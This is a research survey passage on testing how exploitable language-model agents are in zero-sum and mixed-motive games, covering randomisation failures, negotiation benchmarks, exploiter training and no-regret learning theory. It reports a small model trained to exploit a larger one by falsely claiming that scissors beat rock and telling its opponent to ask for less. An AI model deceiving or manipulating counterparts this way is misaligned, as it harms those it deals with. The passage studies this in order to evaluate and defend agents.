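Yang and Zhang report that the models could derive the correct strategy but didn't carry it out. As the researchers varied the stakes, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 switched abruptly from one side to the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 followed less regular patterns that were also wrong. The second row of the table shows why the uneven version is a better test than ordinary matching pennies, where a model could get the right probabilities by remembering to play each side half the time.

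The losses in the table are calculated rather than observed, because the researchers didn't run an exploiter. Each call was a separate one-round game, and an opponent meeting the model for the first time might not know which side the model favours. An exploiter that could query a copy of the model would find out with a few calls.

Asking for several choices in one conversation brought the average closer to the target but created a new pattern. When asked for two answers with a 49% chance of "1", the models tended to give "0" and then "1" to balance it. When asked for ten answers with a 15% chance, most models gave exactly one "1" nearly every time, whereas truly random answers would contain exactly one only about 35% of the time. An opponent who has already seen the "1" can therefore predict the remaining answers. Only an exploiter that sees the history of play would find this weakness, as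 with the player that alternates between heads and tails.

A random-number tool may solve the problem. Yang and Zhang say that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 produced the right distribution when explicitly asked to use code, although they don't show the data. A tester should therefore state whether the model has such a tool and report two scores. The first is the exploitability of the probabilities the model names, which measures whether it can solve the game. The second is the exploitability of the moves it makes, which measures whether it can also carry out the solution.

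Changing the story can make a model abandon the calculation. In another of Yang and Zhang's games, a start-up and a larger rival each choose a luxury or an affordable product. The start-up earns $10 million if it alone chooses luxury, $15 million if it alone chooses affordable, and nothing if the choices match. The rival wants to drive it out of business. In one reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose luxury for the start-up, reasoning that the rival would expect it to pursue the $15 million and would choose affordable to block it. A rival who reasoned one step further would also choose luxury, leaving the start-up with nothing. Choosing at random, with a 60% chance of luxury, would have guaranteed the start-up an average of $6 million.

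An exploiter benefits if the model's depth of reasoning also stays the same from round to round. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports such a fixed depth for Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from 2024. In a ten-round game where players pay into a shared pot, people gradually contribute less, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. The models also didn't defect in the known final round. This is weak evidence about newer models, because it comes from an independent researcher's working draft on one old family, and no player in the game was trying to exploit the models.

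### Scripted players as a yardstick

Simple programs are useful opponents because the tester knows exactly how they play. *CATTLE TRADE* (Müller and Müller, 2026) tests seven low-cost language models in a card game with three such programs. Four players collect sets of animals through auctions and secret trades. In a secret trade, one player offers face-down money cards, some of which are worth nothing, for another's animals. The other player can accept without looking or make a counteroffer. A player's final score is the total value of its completed sets multiplied by the number of those sets.

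The players' scores don't add up to a fixed total, so only the competition to win is zero-sum. Exploitability doesn't apply, because the game has four players, but the comparison with the programs is still informative. Each of the six main models played 28 games against various combinations of three programs, so a player of average strength would win a quarter of its games.

| Model | Games won against three programs |
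|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 10.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0% |

With so few games, the true rate for Gemini 3 Flash could be anywhere from about 49% to 82%, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be luck. All the models ran at low reasoning effort, so they might do better at higher effort.

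Much of the weaker models' trouble came from their own mistakes rather than an opponent's skill. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite bid more money than it had in 1.2% of auctions, which the programs never did. It also started trades after running out of money, so an opponent could beat its offer with the smallest counteroffer. DeepSeek v3.2 once raised its own bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds. Müller and Müller note that the model might have valued the card highly, but nobody else was bidding during those rounds. Malformed replies occurred in fewer than 1% of cases and don't explain the results.

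The program TrackerAgent comes closest to being an exploiter. It remembers every card and payment it has seen, estimates each rival's money and bids just above what the rival can afford. The games with two TrackerAgents were the hardest for the language models, and only Gemini 3 Flash won most of them. The models received the same information in their prompts, so TrackerAgent's advantage came from using it better. A tester could measure how much of a model's loss was due to exploitation by comparing these games with ones in which TrackerAgent doesn't estimate its rivals' money.

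### Training one language model to exploit another

Piche and colleagues came closer to a full exploitation test by training one language model against a frozen copy of another. In their main game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins each round. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values each at 1. The players send one message each and then state how many coins they want. If their claims total more than ten, they receive coins in proportion to their claims. They see each other's hands and claims before the next round.

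The players do best jointly when whoever has the winning hand takes all the coins. If each has the winning hand half the time, each then averages 50 a round. A player can also ignore its opponent and always claim ten coins. At worst, it gets five coins, worth 50 or 5 depending on its hand, so it can guarantee itself an average of 27.5 a round, which is its security level.

The exploiter was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024 that learned by trial and error to increase its own payoff. Its opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model from 2025, running at low reasoning effort. The small model did poorly at first, but after about 50 training steps its payoff rose above the larger model's, and the gap kept widening. In one of its tricks, it falsely said that scissors beat rock, claimed the coins and got the larger model to ask for less by telling it to.

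This is much stronger evidence of exploitation than an ordinary defeat. The large model didn't change during training, yet its payoff fell as the small model learned to play against it. The exploiter was the smaller model, so general ability can't explain the result. The pattern appeared across three training runs, and one run against GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, gave a similar result. A tester could also replay rounds without the false claim about scissors to see how often the large model misreads the hands on its own.

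Models can also learn to exploit others without anyone intending it. Piche and colleagues had models from several families play against copies of themselves, with each copy learning to maximise its own payoff. Every model ended up playing greedily in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, the models told the truth about their hands but still claimed every coin.

### Training a model to reciprocate

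Piche and colleagues also trained a model to resist such opponents, using a method called Advantage Alignment. In ordinary training, an action becomes more likely if it led to a higher payoff than usual. The difference is the action's *advantage*, written A¹ for the agent and A² for its opponent. Advantage Alignment adds a second term, so that the agent learns from

A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ × (the sum of γᵗ⁻ᵏA¹ₖ over all earlier rounds k).

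Here t is the current round, β sets the weight of the added term, and γ, which is below 1, makes recent rounds count more. If the agent has been doing well lately, the sum is positive and training favours actions that help the opponent. If it has been doing badly, the sum is negative and training favours actions that hurt the opponent.

For example, suppose an action leaves the agent 1 worse off and its opponent 3 better off, and βγ is 0.5. If the sum is +1, the total is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so the agent becomes more likely to help. If the sum is −1, the total is −1 − 1.5 = −2.5, so the agent becomes less likely to help. The agent learns a form of tit-for-tat even in games where nobody has labelled the moves "cooperate" and "defect".

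The table gives average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split for three versions of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Tested model | With a copy of itself | Against a greedy model | Greedy model's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for its own payoff (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained for the joint payoff | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Trained with Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The model trained for the joint payoff scores 22.4 above its security level with a copy of itself, but 10 below it against the greedy model. In the same pairings, the reciprocating model scores 14.1 above and only 1.3 below. It gives up about a third of the gain from cooperation to avoid most of the loss. However, it took the larger share when paired with the model trained for the joint payoff, averaging 44.9 to its partner's 37.1.

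The average of 41.6 also includes two failed training runs, out of eight, that ended in greedy play. If both scored 27.5 with copies of themselves, the other six averaged about 46. The tester should report each run separately, because someone who deploys the model will get the result of one run, not the average.

Piche and colleagues then trained new exploiters against frozen copies of the reciprocating model. The exploiters couldn't gain an advantage and learned to cooperate, because cooperation gave them higher scores. This is the right way to test a defence, but exploiters trained differently or for longer could still find a weakness. The method may also be hard to transfer to other models. When the researchers applied it to Olmo3 7B Instruct without adjusting the settings, training failed in all three runs and the model produced malformed replies.

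Prompting a model to reciprocate takes fewer resources than training it to do so. Piche and colleagues found that prompts could produce play resembling tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but the prompted models cooperated less reliably than the trained ones in the two games about dividing items.

### Why recent models defect

The frozen models in that experiment were too trusting, but other recent models rarely cooperate when a game lasts only one round. *CoopEval* tested six models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a game with a shared pot. Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that a player scores 0 when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. In all four games, a player can guarantee itself at least 0 by defecting, so a negative score is below its security level.

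| Model | One round | Repeated game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | −0.13 | 0.50 |

Only GPT-4o, by far the oldest model, often cooperated in the one-round games. It cooperated about half the time in three of them and about a fifth of the time in the shared-pot game. The other models defected almost every time. Their positive scores came partly from exploiting GPT-4o, since they could not all have scored above 0 by defecting against each other. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which models with higher scores gradually replaced those with lower ones. The average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as the cooperators disappeared.

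GPT-4o was therefore exploitable by the strictest standard, even though its opponents did nothing more sophisticated than defect. The test let models submit probabilities for their actions, and GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one action was always better but still randomised to "stay unpredictable". That would be sensible in matching pennies, but in these games it only lowered GPT-4o's score.

The recent models were told to maximise their own points, and defecting does that in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, so their defection doesn't show that they can't cooperate. Every model's score rose substantially in the repeated game, where each round had an 80% chance of leading to another and the models saw the previous three rounds. A tester who used only one-round games would rate these models hard to exploit but learn almost nothing about whether they can reciprocate.

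The models showed different weaknesses under other rules. When they could sign contracts for binding payments to each other, the average score across all models rose to 0.80. This was the most cooperative setting in the study, but some models could still do very well at others' expense. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, above the score for full cooperation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, with wide variation between games, and was sometimes "overly nice".

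### Haggling and lopsided deals

In TERMS-Bench, a model bargains over a price with a scripted buyer or seller for up to ten rounds. Each side has a private limit. If the seller will accept $60 and the buyer will pay $100, there is $40 to share. A price of $75 gives the buyer $25 of that $40, for a score of 0.625. Payoffs are linear in the price and neither side gains anything without a deal, so the Nash bargaining solution gives each side a score of 0.5.

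The table includes a simple program that ignores its opponent and moves 30% of the remaining distance towards its own limit with each offer.

| Agent | Share of feasible deals reached | Average share of the gains in a deal | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 52.2% | 0.36 | 0.19 |
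| 30% program | 99.9% | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The first three models reach agreement at almost the same rate, but their shares of the gains differ considerably. GPT-4o-mini's low score comes largely from the deals it failed to make. If it had reached agreement 99% of the time at the same average share, it would have scored 0.36, almost twice its actual score. The opponent also loses out when a deal fails, so much of GPT-4o-mini's loss was not a gain for the opponent.

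The test rewards agents for driving a hard bargain as well as for resisting exploitation. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, took 70% of the gains in its deals, well above an equal split. A tester interested only in resistance could cap the score at 0.5.

One type of counterpart bargains hard and sends messages that pressure the model. Most models earned the least against it, but it follows a fixed rule and doesn't search for a particular model's weaknesses.

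Zhang and colleagues compared counterparts whose messages gave clues about their attitude with counterparts whose messages gave little away. The messages never affected the prices that the counterpart offered or accepted. All 13 models earned less when they had the clues, even though the clues should have helped them. The loss ranged from 0.009 for GPT-5.4 to 0.063 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led models to concede too much and that pressure made their play brittle. An exploiter could try to use tone to produce these effects, and a tester could measure them by keeping the offers the same and changing only the words.

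Giving an agent more accurate beliefs about its opponent may not be enough to improve its play. Zhang and colleagues gave some models the correct probabilities for the counterpart's hidden type. For Claude Opus 4.7, this closed only 1% of the gap to the best possible play against that counterpart. GPT-4o-mini hardly improved even when told the type outright, so its main problem was using the information rather than finding it. Comparing an agent's play with and without this information can help a tester decide whether the agent needs a better model of its opponent or a better way to choose its moves.

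Lopsided deals can also occur between identical models. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) had the same model play both sides in AgenticPay, a set of 160 shopping and rental negotiations. The players bargained over price and terms such as delivery or lease length. Their agreements captured only 57% to 67% of the possible joint gain on average, depending on the model. At most 8.9% of any model's agreements were both efficient and fair.

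A deal counted as fair if the product of the two sides' payoffs, each measured as a fraction of the largest possible joint gain, was at least 0.20. This standard was generous, since it allowed splits as uneven as about 72–28 when the players captured the whole gain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to full efficiency in 21.2% of its agreements, but only 8.5% were also fair.

Both players were the same model, so their different roles, rather than unequal ability, can explain these results. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 45.6 as a buyer and 37.8 as a seller, while the open model Qwen3-VL-32B scored 23.1 as a buyer and 30.8 as a seller. A tester who put a Gemini buyer against a Qwen seller only once could easily mistake the effect of the roles for exploitation.

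Liu and colleagues also ran a small test with a dishonest buyer, which offered the full asking price but slipped an extreme condition into its message, such as a century of refunds or a rent frozen for life. Sellers based on GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-32B consistently refused. The buyer followed a script and didn't adapt to the refusals, so the result shows only that these sellers resisted this rather obvious trick.

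*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It tested language models against rational and adversarial opponents in auctions, markets and shared-pot games with known equilibria. The models conceded too much and were vulnerable to pressure and to *anchoring*, in which an extreme first offer influences the rest of the negotiation. The tests against adversarial opponents are more relevant to exploitation, because a departure from equilibrium isn't always a weakness in a mixed-motive game.

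Specialised programs may be tougher opponents than other language models. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several leading language models and programs that updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule, all under the same conditions. The programs earned the most, using aggressive proposals that the other side often rejected. People and language models earned similar totals within their own groups, although the models made more cautious proposals. These results make the programs good candidates for the role of exploiter, but don't prove that they would exploit language models in a direct match.

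### Did the weaker model lose or was it exploited?

Many studies pair a stronger language model with a weaker one and find that the stronger one earns more. This alone doesn't show exploitation, because weaker models can also earn less through their own mistakes, such as missing deals or overbidding. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that some models got much better deals than others in simulated consumer purchases, but that models also lost money by overspending or agreeing to unreasonable terms.

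*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, a Princeton senior thesis, uses an *exploitation index*, which compares a model's payoff with a fair share rather than with the opponent's payoff. In the first two games, dividing items and negotiating a diplomatic accord, the fair share comes from the Nash bargaining solution. In the third, players decide which public projects to fund, and the fair share comes from *Lindahl cost sharing*, in which people pay more towards a project the more they value it.

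A simple index of this kind is the payoff divided by the fair payoff, minus 1. In the earlier example of Ann and Ben, Ann's fair payoff was 8.25 and Ben's was 5.5. If Ann got both the book and the hat, her payoff would be 9 and Ben's 5, so her index would be +0.09 and his −0.09. If they failed to agree, both would score −1. The tester therefore can't tell from a negative index alone who caused the loss, and has to look at both players' figures.

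In all three games of the thesis, more capable models generally earned more, while stronger competition lowered the total earned. Signs of exploitation were clearest in the item and accord games. In the funding game, the main problem was coordinating when money was scarce. Preliminary results with more than two players suggest that the advantage of stronger models can persist or grow, partly because they form coalitions.

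These findings, particularly those for larger groups, deserve less weight than peer-reviewed ones. They could also change with a different measure of capability. The thesis uses a model's rating on LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. In the cattle game, the models' ranking broadly matched their LMArena ratings at the top and bottom. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which came second of the seven models, had the lowest score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from other tests.

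Smithline and colleagues compare models in bargaining another way, by treating the choice of model as a strategy. They estimate each model's payoff against each of the others and look for the equilibria of the resulting larger game. In this game, regret is the gain from switching to another model. High regret shows that the chosen model did badly but not that its opponent exploited it, and low regret shows only that no other model in the study would have done much better.

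To distinguish exploitation from weak play, the tester can also have the weaker model play a copy of itself. Suppose two players divide gains worth 10, and a fair split gives each player 5. The numbers below are invented.

| Match | Weaker model | Other player |
|---|---|---|
| With a copy of itself | 3 | 3 |
| With stronger model A | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| With stronger model B | 2 | 7 |

The weaker model gets less than its fair share in every match. With model A, it earns less than its opponent but more than it would with a copy of itself, because A finds gains that two weaker models would miss. Only the match with model B is a clear sign of exploitation, because the weaker model earns 1 less than it would with its copy, while B takes well over half the gains.

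Even the result with A may hide some exploitation. The tester can check by pairing the weaker model with an honest control, a version of A told to propose only fair divisions. If the weaker model then earns 4.5, the ordinary version of A is lowering the weaker model's earnings by 1 through its demands. If the weaker model still earns about 3.5, the shortfall comes from its own play.

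## Comparing results across the two kinds of game

An agent's results in matching pennies and in a bargaining game may both be reported as payoffs per round, but equal payoffs can mean very different things. Garcia Segura and colleagues, for example, used their steering method, ShapeLLM, to exploit an ordinary learner in four games. Both agents ran on gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model from 2024.

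### One attack in four games

The payoffs differ slightly from those used so far. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5. In Chicken, the players get 2 each if both swerve and −5 each if they crash. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 3. In the Stag Hunt, two stag hunters get 4 each and two hare hunters get 1 each. Otherwise, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets 0. The security level is 0 in matching pennies and 1 in the other three games, where a player can guarantee it by defecting, swerving or hunting hares.

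After training, each pair played 100 matches of 20 rounds. The first two numerical columns are averages over five training runs, and the others are calculated from those averages and the payoff tables. The last column is the tested agent's contribution to NashConv, counting only switches to a single action.

| Game | Exploiter | Tested agent | Payoff gap | Shortfall from security level | Possible gain from switching |
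|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3.96 | 0.10 | 3.86 | 0.90 | About 1 |
| Matching pennies | 0.99 | −0.99 | 1.98 | 0.99 | At least 0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.98 | 1.01 | 1.97 | None | None |
| Stag Hunt | 3.96 | 3.96 | 0 | None | None |

The payoff gap is almost the same in matching pennies and Chicken, because players in Chicken divide a fixed total of 4 whenever they don't crash, much as in a zero-sum game. But the agent in matching pennies lost nearly every round of a game in which it could have broken even, while the agent in Chicken got its security level. The Chicken agent was also playing a best response, since going straight against an opponent who goes straight means losing 5.

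The Chicken agent did fall 0.99 short of the payoff from mutual swerving, which is the natural fair baseline. It lost the contest over who has to swerve, but still received at least as much as it could have guaranteed itself.

Two ordinary learners without an exploiter averaged 2 each in Chicken, but in all ten runs one player ended up going straight and the other swerving, so the payoff gap was about 2 each time. The exploiter changed only which player got the 3. Even a consistent advantage for one player can have a cause other than exploitation. In a control experiment, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two ordinary learners a running count of past outcomes, and it averaged 2.60 to its opponent's 1.38. When they changed the letters that stood for the opponent's actions, which made the opponent less inclined to swerve at the start, the learner with the count averaged 1.00 and its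 opponent 3.00.

A gap of 2 in a single run of Chicken is therefore no evidence of steering. Better evidence is that the exploiter got the larger payoff in run after run, including against agents that initially swerved about 25%, 50% or 75% of the time.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent learned to cooperate almost every time with a player that almost never did. Press and Dyson's strict extorters can't push a victim's payoff this low, because their rule prevents one player from earning more than the mutual-defection payoff while the other earns less. With these payoffs, the most an extorter could earn is about 3.67, which would leave its victim with 1. The players' total payoff rose from 2 under mutual defection to 4.06, so scoring the pair by total payoff would count the exploitation as an improvement.

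The matching pennies result shows that measuring distance from equilibrium can miss exploitable play. Both-heads and both-tails came up equally often, so each player showed heads about half the time, as in equilibrium. An exploitability score based only on those frequencies would be close to zero. The agent was exploitable because of the order of its moves, or because of differences between runs if some agents always showed heads and others always showed tails. A tester should therefore calculate exploitability separately for each run, using the agent's choices after each history of play.

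Garcia Segura and colleagues also ran a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the exploiter got 6 for mutual cooperation instead of 3, while the tested agent's payoffs stayed the same. The two learned to cooperate, and the exploiter averaged 5.88 and the tested agent 2.86, compared with 1 each for two ordinary learners. The payoff gap of 3.02 was much larger than in matching pennies, although the tested agent earned 1.86 more than its security level.

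Small differences between games in this experiment are weak evidence, because the prompt's format can change the results. The agent's average in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 0.10 to 0.53 when the prompt showed the payoffs as a table instead of a sentence, which nearly halved its shortfall. The same change made little difference in matching pennies. The model was also small and answered with a single letter, without written reasoning, so a larger model might be harder to steer.

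### What a no-regret learner can guarantee

A learner's *regret* is how much more it would have earned by using its best single action in every round, given the moves its opponent made. A *no-regret* learner's average regret per round shrinks to zero or below as the match gets longer, whatever the opponent does. Several simple methods achieve this. For example, *multiplicative weights* keeps a running total of what each action would have earned and gives more probability to actions with higher totals.

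In any game, a no-regret learner earns at least its security level in the long run, because some single action always does at least that well against the opponent's overall mix of moves. The exploiter's result in Chicken could have lasted against such a learner, but its results in the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies could not have.

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) showed that an opponent that plans ahead can secure very nearly its *Stackelberg value* per round against any no-regret learner, provided that the learner has no redundant actions (ones that some mix of its other actions always matches or beats). The Stackelberg value is the most the opponent could expect from a single round if it announced a mixed strategy first and the learner then chose a best response, breaking ties in the opponent's favor.

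In a zero-sum game, the Stackelberg value equals the value of the game, and the opponent can't do better than this in the long run. The learner is fully protected, because guaranteeing its own payoff also limits its opponent's.

In Chicken, the Stackelberg value is 3. If the opponent goes straight in every round, each round adds 1 to the learner's running total for swerving and −5 to its total for going straight, so the learner soon swerves almost every time. Its regret is close to zero because swerving was the best single action against this opponent. The regret guarantee holds, but the learner gets only about 1 per round while the opponent gets about 3.

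Some no-regret learners allow an opponent to earn more than the Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues prove that this can happen in some games with *mean-based* learners, which favour whichever action has the best record so far. Multiplicative weights is one of these. This exploitation is possible only if the learner has at least three actions. The following invented game shows an example, with the exploiter's payoff first.

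| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 1 | −2, −10 | −2, 0 |
| **B** | 0, −20 | −2, 10 | 2, 0 |

The exploiter wants the outcome (B, Right), which gives it a payoff of 2. If it announces that it will play B with probability q, the learner chooses Right only when q is between 1/21 and 1/2, and the exploiter then averages 4q − 2, which is at most 0. The exploiter gets 0 if the learner chooses Left and −2 if the learner chooses Middle. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

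Now suppose they play 100 rounds. The learner starts with Left and then always picks the action with the highest running total. The exploiter plays A for 50 rounds and B for the next 50. After the first half, the totals are 50 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. Three rounds of B bring Left down to −10, so the learner switches to Right in round 54. It stays there until the end, because Middle needs all 50 rounds of B to return to 0. The exploiter gets 2 in each of these 47 rounds, an average of 0.94 per round over the match.

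The learner ends with −10. Its best single action would have earned 0, so its regret is only 0.1 a round. By that measure it did almost as well as it could, even though the exploiter used the learner's favorable A-round history to keep it away from Middle. Over a long match, the same plan would also work against multiplicative weights.

The learner could have detected the problem by checking each of its actions separately. In the 47 rounds in which it chose Right, Middle would have earned it 470. A *no-swap-regret* learner checks every action this way, and Deng and colleagues prove that its opponent can't earn more than the Stackelberg value in any game. The same is true of an ordinary no-regret learner that has only two actions. This limit doesn't guarantee the learner a good result, since in Chicken it earns only 1 when its opponent gets the Stackelberg value.

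Even the zero-sum guarantee applies only in the long run. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) studies how much an opponent can gain in a match of fixed length. Suppose Even plays matching pennies using multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 0.1, and Odd alternates between heads and tails. In odd-numbered rounds, Even has seen both sides equally often, so it has no preference. In even-numbered rounds, Even has seen one more head than tails, so it chooses heads with a probability of about 55%, and Odd shows tails. Odd gains an average of about 0.1 units in each even-numbered round and 0.05 per round overall, for a total of about 5 units over 100 rounds.

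A slower learner loses less to this pattern, and designers usually lower the learning rate for longer matches. A small loss in a short zero-sum match is therefore normal for a learning agent, and a tester who knows the learning rule can calculate how large the loss should be.

Finding the best exploiter is also harder outside zero-sum games. Assos and colleagues give a fast method for finding the exploiter's best plan, a fixed mixed strategy, against an idealised, continuously updating version of multiplicative weights in any two-player zero-sum game. For general games, they consider a learner that always best-responds to the history so far. They prove that no algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the exploiter's best total in a reasonable time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof uses short matches and doesn't rule out a fast method that is nearly optimal over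 long ones. Still, a failed search for an exploiter is even weaker evidence of safety in a mixed-motive game than in a zero-sum one.

An exploiter facing more than one learner can lose its guarantee of earning the Stackelberg value. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners in which the exploiter earns less than this value. An attack that works against one learner may therefore fail when a second one joins.

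### Safe play and punishment

Minimax play protects an agent in a zero-sum game whatever its opponent believes, but punishment in a mixed-motive game works only if the opponent expects it and has enough to lose. Suppose a receiver in the 12-round ultimatum game accepts the first offer of 0.2 but then rejects everything. The sender thinks the receiver will do this with probability p, and otherwise accept every offer. Offering 0.2 throughout gives the sender an expected total of

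0.8 + 11 × 0.8 × (1 − p) = 9.6 − 8.8p.

The sender earns 7.2 if it offers 0.4 throughout and the receiver accepts. It makes this offer only if it estimates the probability p that the receiver will carry out the threat at above about 27%. If its estimate is lower and the receiver does carry out the threat, the receiver earns 0.2 in the whole match, instead of the 2.4 it could have earned by accepting every offer.

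The required belief depends on what the sender stands to lose. A sender that values only what it keeps above 0.5 gains 0.3 from a successful offer of 0.2 and 0.1 from an offer of 0.4. It will raise its offer only if it thinks punishment is at least 73% likely.

A fixed script can't learn from being punished, so a tester who uses only scripted exploiters will see how much payoff the agent loses by punishing them, but not what punishment can achieve against an opponent that learns.

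Neither defence can replace the other. In the ultimatum game, every strategy guarantees the receiver the same minimum payoff of 0, so minimax gives it no reason to reject a low offer. In a zero-sum game, the agent cannot punish its opponent by accepting a lower payoff itself.

### One defence, two different tests

Alon and colleagues say their defence had similar results in the ultimatum game and the hidden-table game, and conclude that it made both outcomes fairer. The protected row player gained 2 a round in the hidden-table game, but the protected receiver often earned less than it would have without the defence. The two tests also differ in much more than the kind of game.

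| | Ultimatum game | Hidden-table game |
|---|---|---|
| Protected agent | Level-0 receiver, deceived by a disguise | Level-1 row player, caught bluffing |
| Exploiter | Level-1 sender | Level-2 column player |
| Private information | The sender knows its own type | The row player may know the payoff table |
| Rewards | Visible after each round | Hidden until the end |
| What triggers the alarm | Unusual sequences of offers or unusual total rewards | Unusual frequencies of moves |
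| Fallback policy | Reject every offer | Play the minimax row |
| Main score | Ratio of the players' rewards | Difference between the players' rewards |
| False alarms | Tested with a random sender | No figure given |

The protected agent is a naive victim in one test and tries to deceive its opponent in the other. The tests differ in so many ways that the results can't show whether the defence works better in one kind of game, or why.

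The results do support a narrower claim, that in two quite different settings an agent detected behaviour that none of its models predicted, changed its policy and reduced the difference between the players' payoffs. Both settings use the alarm that detects this behaviour, but each has a fallback policy designed for its own game.

A better comparison would change one row of the table at a time. For example, the tester could hide the receiver's rewards in the ultimatum game, or let an informed row player in the hidden-table game calculate its rewards and use them to trigger the alarm. To change only the kind of game, the tester could keep the hidden-table game's players, depths, information and number of rounds, and give both players a bonus for certain outcomes. The bonus should depend on both players' moves, so that the protected agent can withhold it.

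Tests of language models also have to control for the prompt. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents based on Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. In the two-player version, the whole resource is worth 2 to each player, the players receive shares in proportion to their bids, and each pays what it bid. At the Nash equilibrium, each player bids 0.5 and earns 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each earns 0.9.

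The agents moved to the equilibrium when told to maximise their profit in the current round only. They approached the best joint result when the prompt described a ten-round game, explained the benefit of low bids and suggested punishing an opponent that took advantage. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their findings depend on the prompt and the model. If a tester describes matching pennies as a contest and the prisoner's dilemma as a continuing relationship, any difference in the results could come from the descriptions. The prompts for both games should state the goal and the number of rounds in the same way.

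One round of that experiment also shows that an agent can fall behind its opponent and still benefit. An agent that bid 0.1 while its opponent bid 0.2 earned about 0.57 to the opponent's 1.13. The agent noted in its written reasoning that this was still more than the 0.50 it had earned at the start, and it kept its bid at 0.1.

### Reading the two results together

The table below assumes the tester has set the pass marks in advance. In the zero-sum game, the agent passes if a trained exploiter can't push its payoff far below the game's value. In the mixed-motive game, it passes if it stays near or above its security level against an exploiter, doesn't fall far short of the fair baseline, and cooperates with a reciprocator.

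| Zero-sum | Mixed-motive | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The agent is hard to predict and can refuse bad terms without refusing good ones | Whether the exploiters can beat an agent with a known weakness |
| Pass | Fail | The agent can play safe but gives in to demands, or treats fair partners as threats | Whether it failed with the exploiter or the reciprocator |
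| Fail | Pass | The agent reciprocates well but its moves are predictable | Whether a random-number tool or a fallback policy removes the loss |
| Fail | Fail | The agent is easy to exploit, or doesn't understand the games | Invalid moves and results against a random opponent |

Two simple strategies from the earlier examples produce the mixed results. Minimax play passes in matching pennies but always defects in the prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat does well in the prisoner's dilemma, but in matching pennies it loses to an opponent that alternates, because it copies that opponent's previous move.

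These examples, and Schelling's observation about when players want to be predictable, are reasons to doubt that results in one kind of game predict results in the other. But both kinds require an agent to read the rules correctly and notice patterns in its opponent's play, so the two scores could still rise together.

To find out, a tester would have to run many agents through both kinds of game. The four-game experiment can't answer the question because it used a single model. Small samples could easily miss a real correlation, since with six agents a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and with 13 about 0.56. Part of any correlation could also reflect general ability, because a model that misreads payoff tables will do badly in both kinds of game. Comparing agents that do equally well against random opponents would reduce this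 problem.

### Three scoring errors

The first error is to pool scores from different games. In the four-game experiment, the tested agent had severe losses in the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies, but a large gain in the Stag Hunt hid them in the average. Its average score was 1.02, which is 0.27 above its average security level (the score it could guarantee itself) of 0.75.

Raw payoff gaps can be misleading even without pooling, since a designer can double any gap by doubling the payoffs. One remedy is to divide the agent's shortfall from its security level by the largest shortfall possible in that game. The agent fell short by 0.90 out of a possible 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.99 out of a possible 1 in matching pennies, so it scores 90% and 99%. It scores zero in Chicken and the Stag Hunt. However, the scaled score depends on the worst payoff in the table. If a crash in Chicken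 lost the agent 50 points instead of 5, the same shortfall would produce a much smaller score.

Ranking agents by how many matches they win is even worse. The exploiter won in three of the four games and tied in the Stag Hunt, but a count of wins does not distinguish an agent left with 1.01 in Chicken from one left with 0.10 in the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, ranking by wins would also put always-defect near the top and tit-for-tat at the bottom.

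### A minimal reporting form

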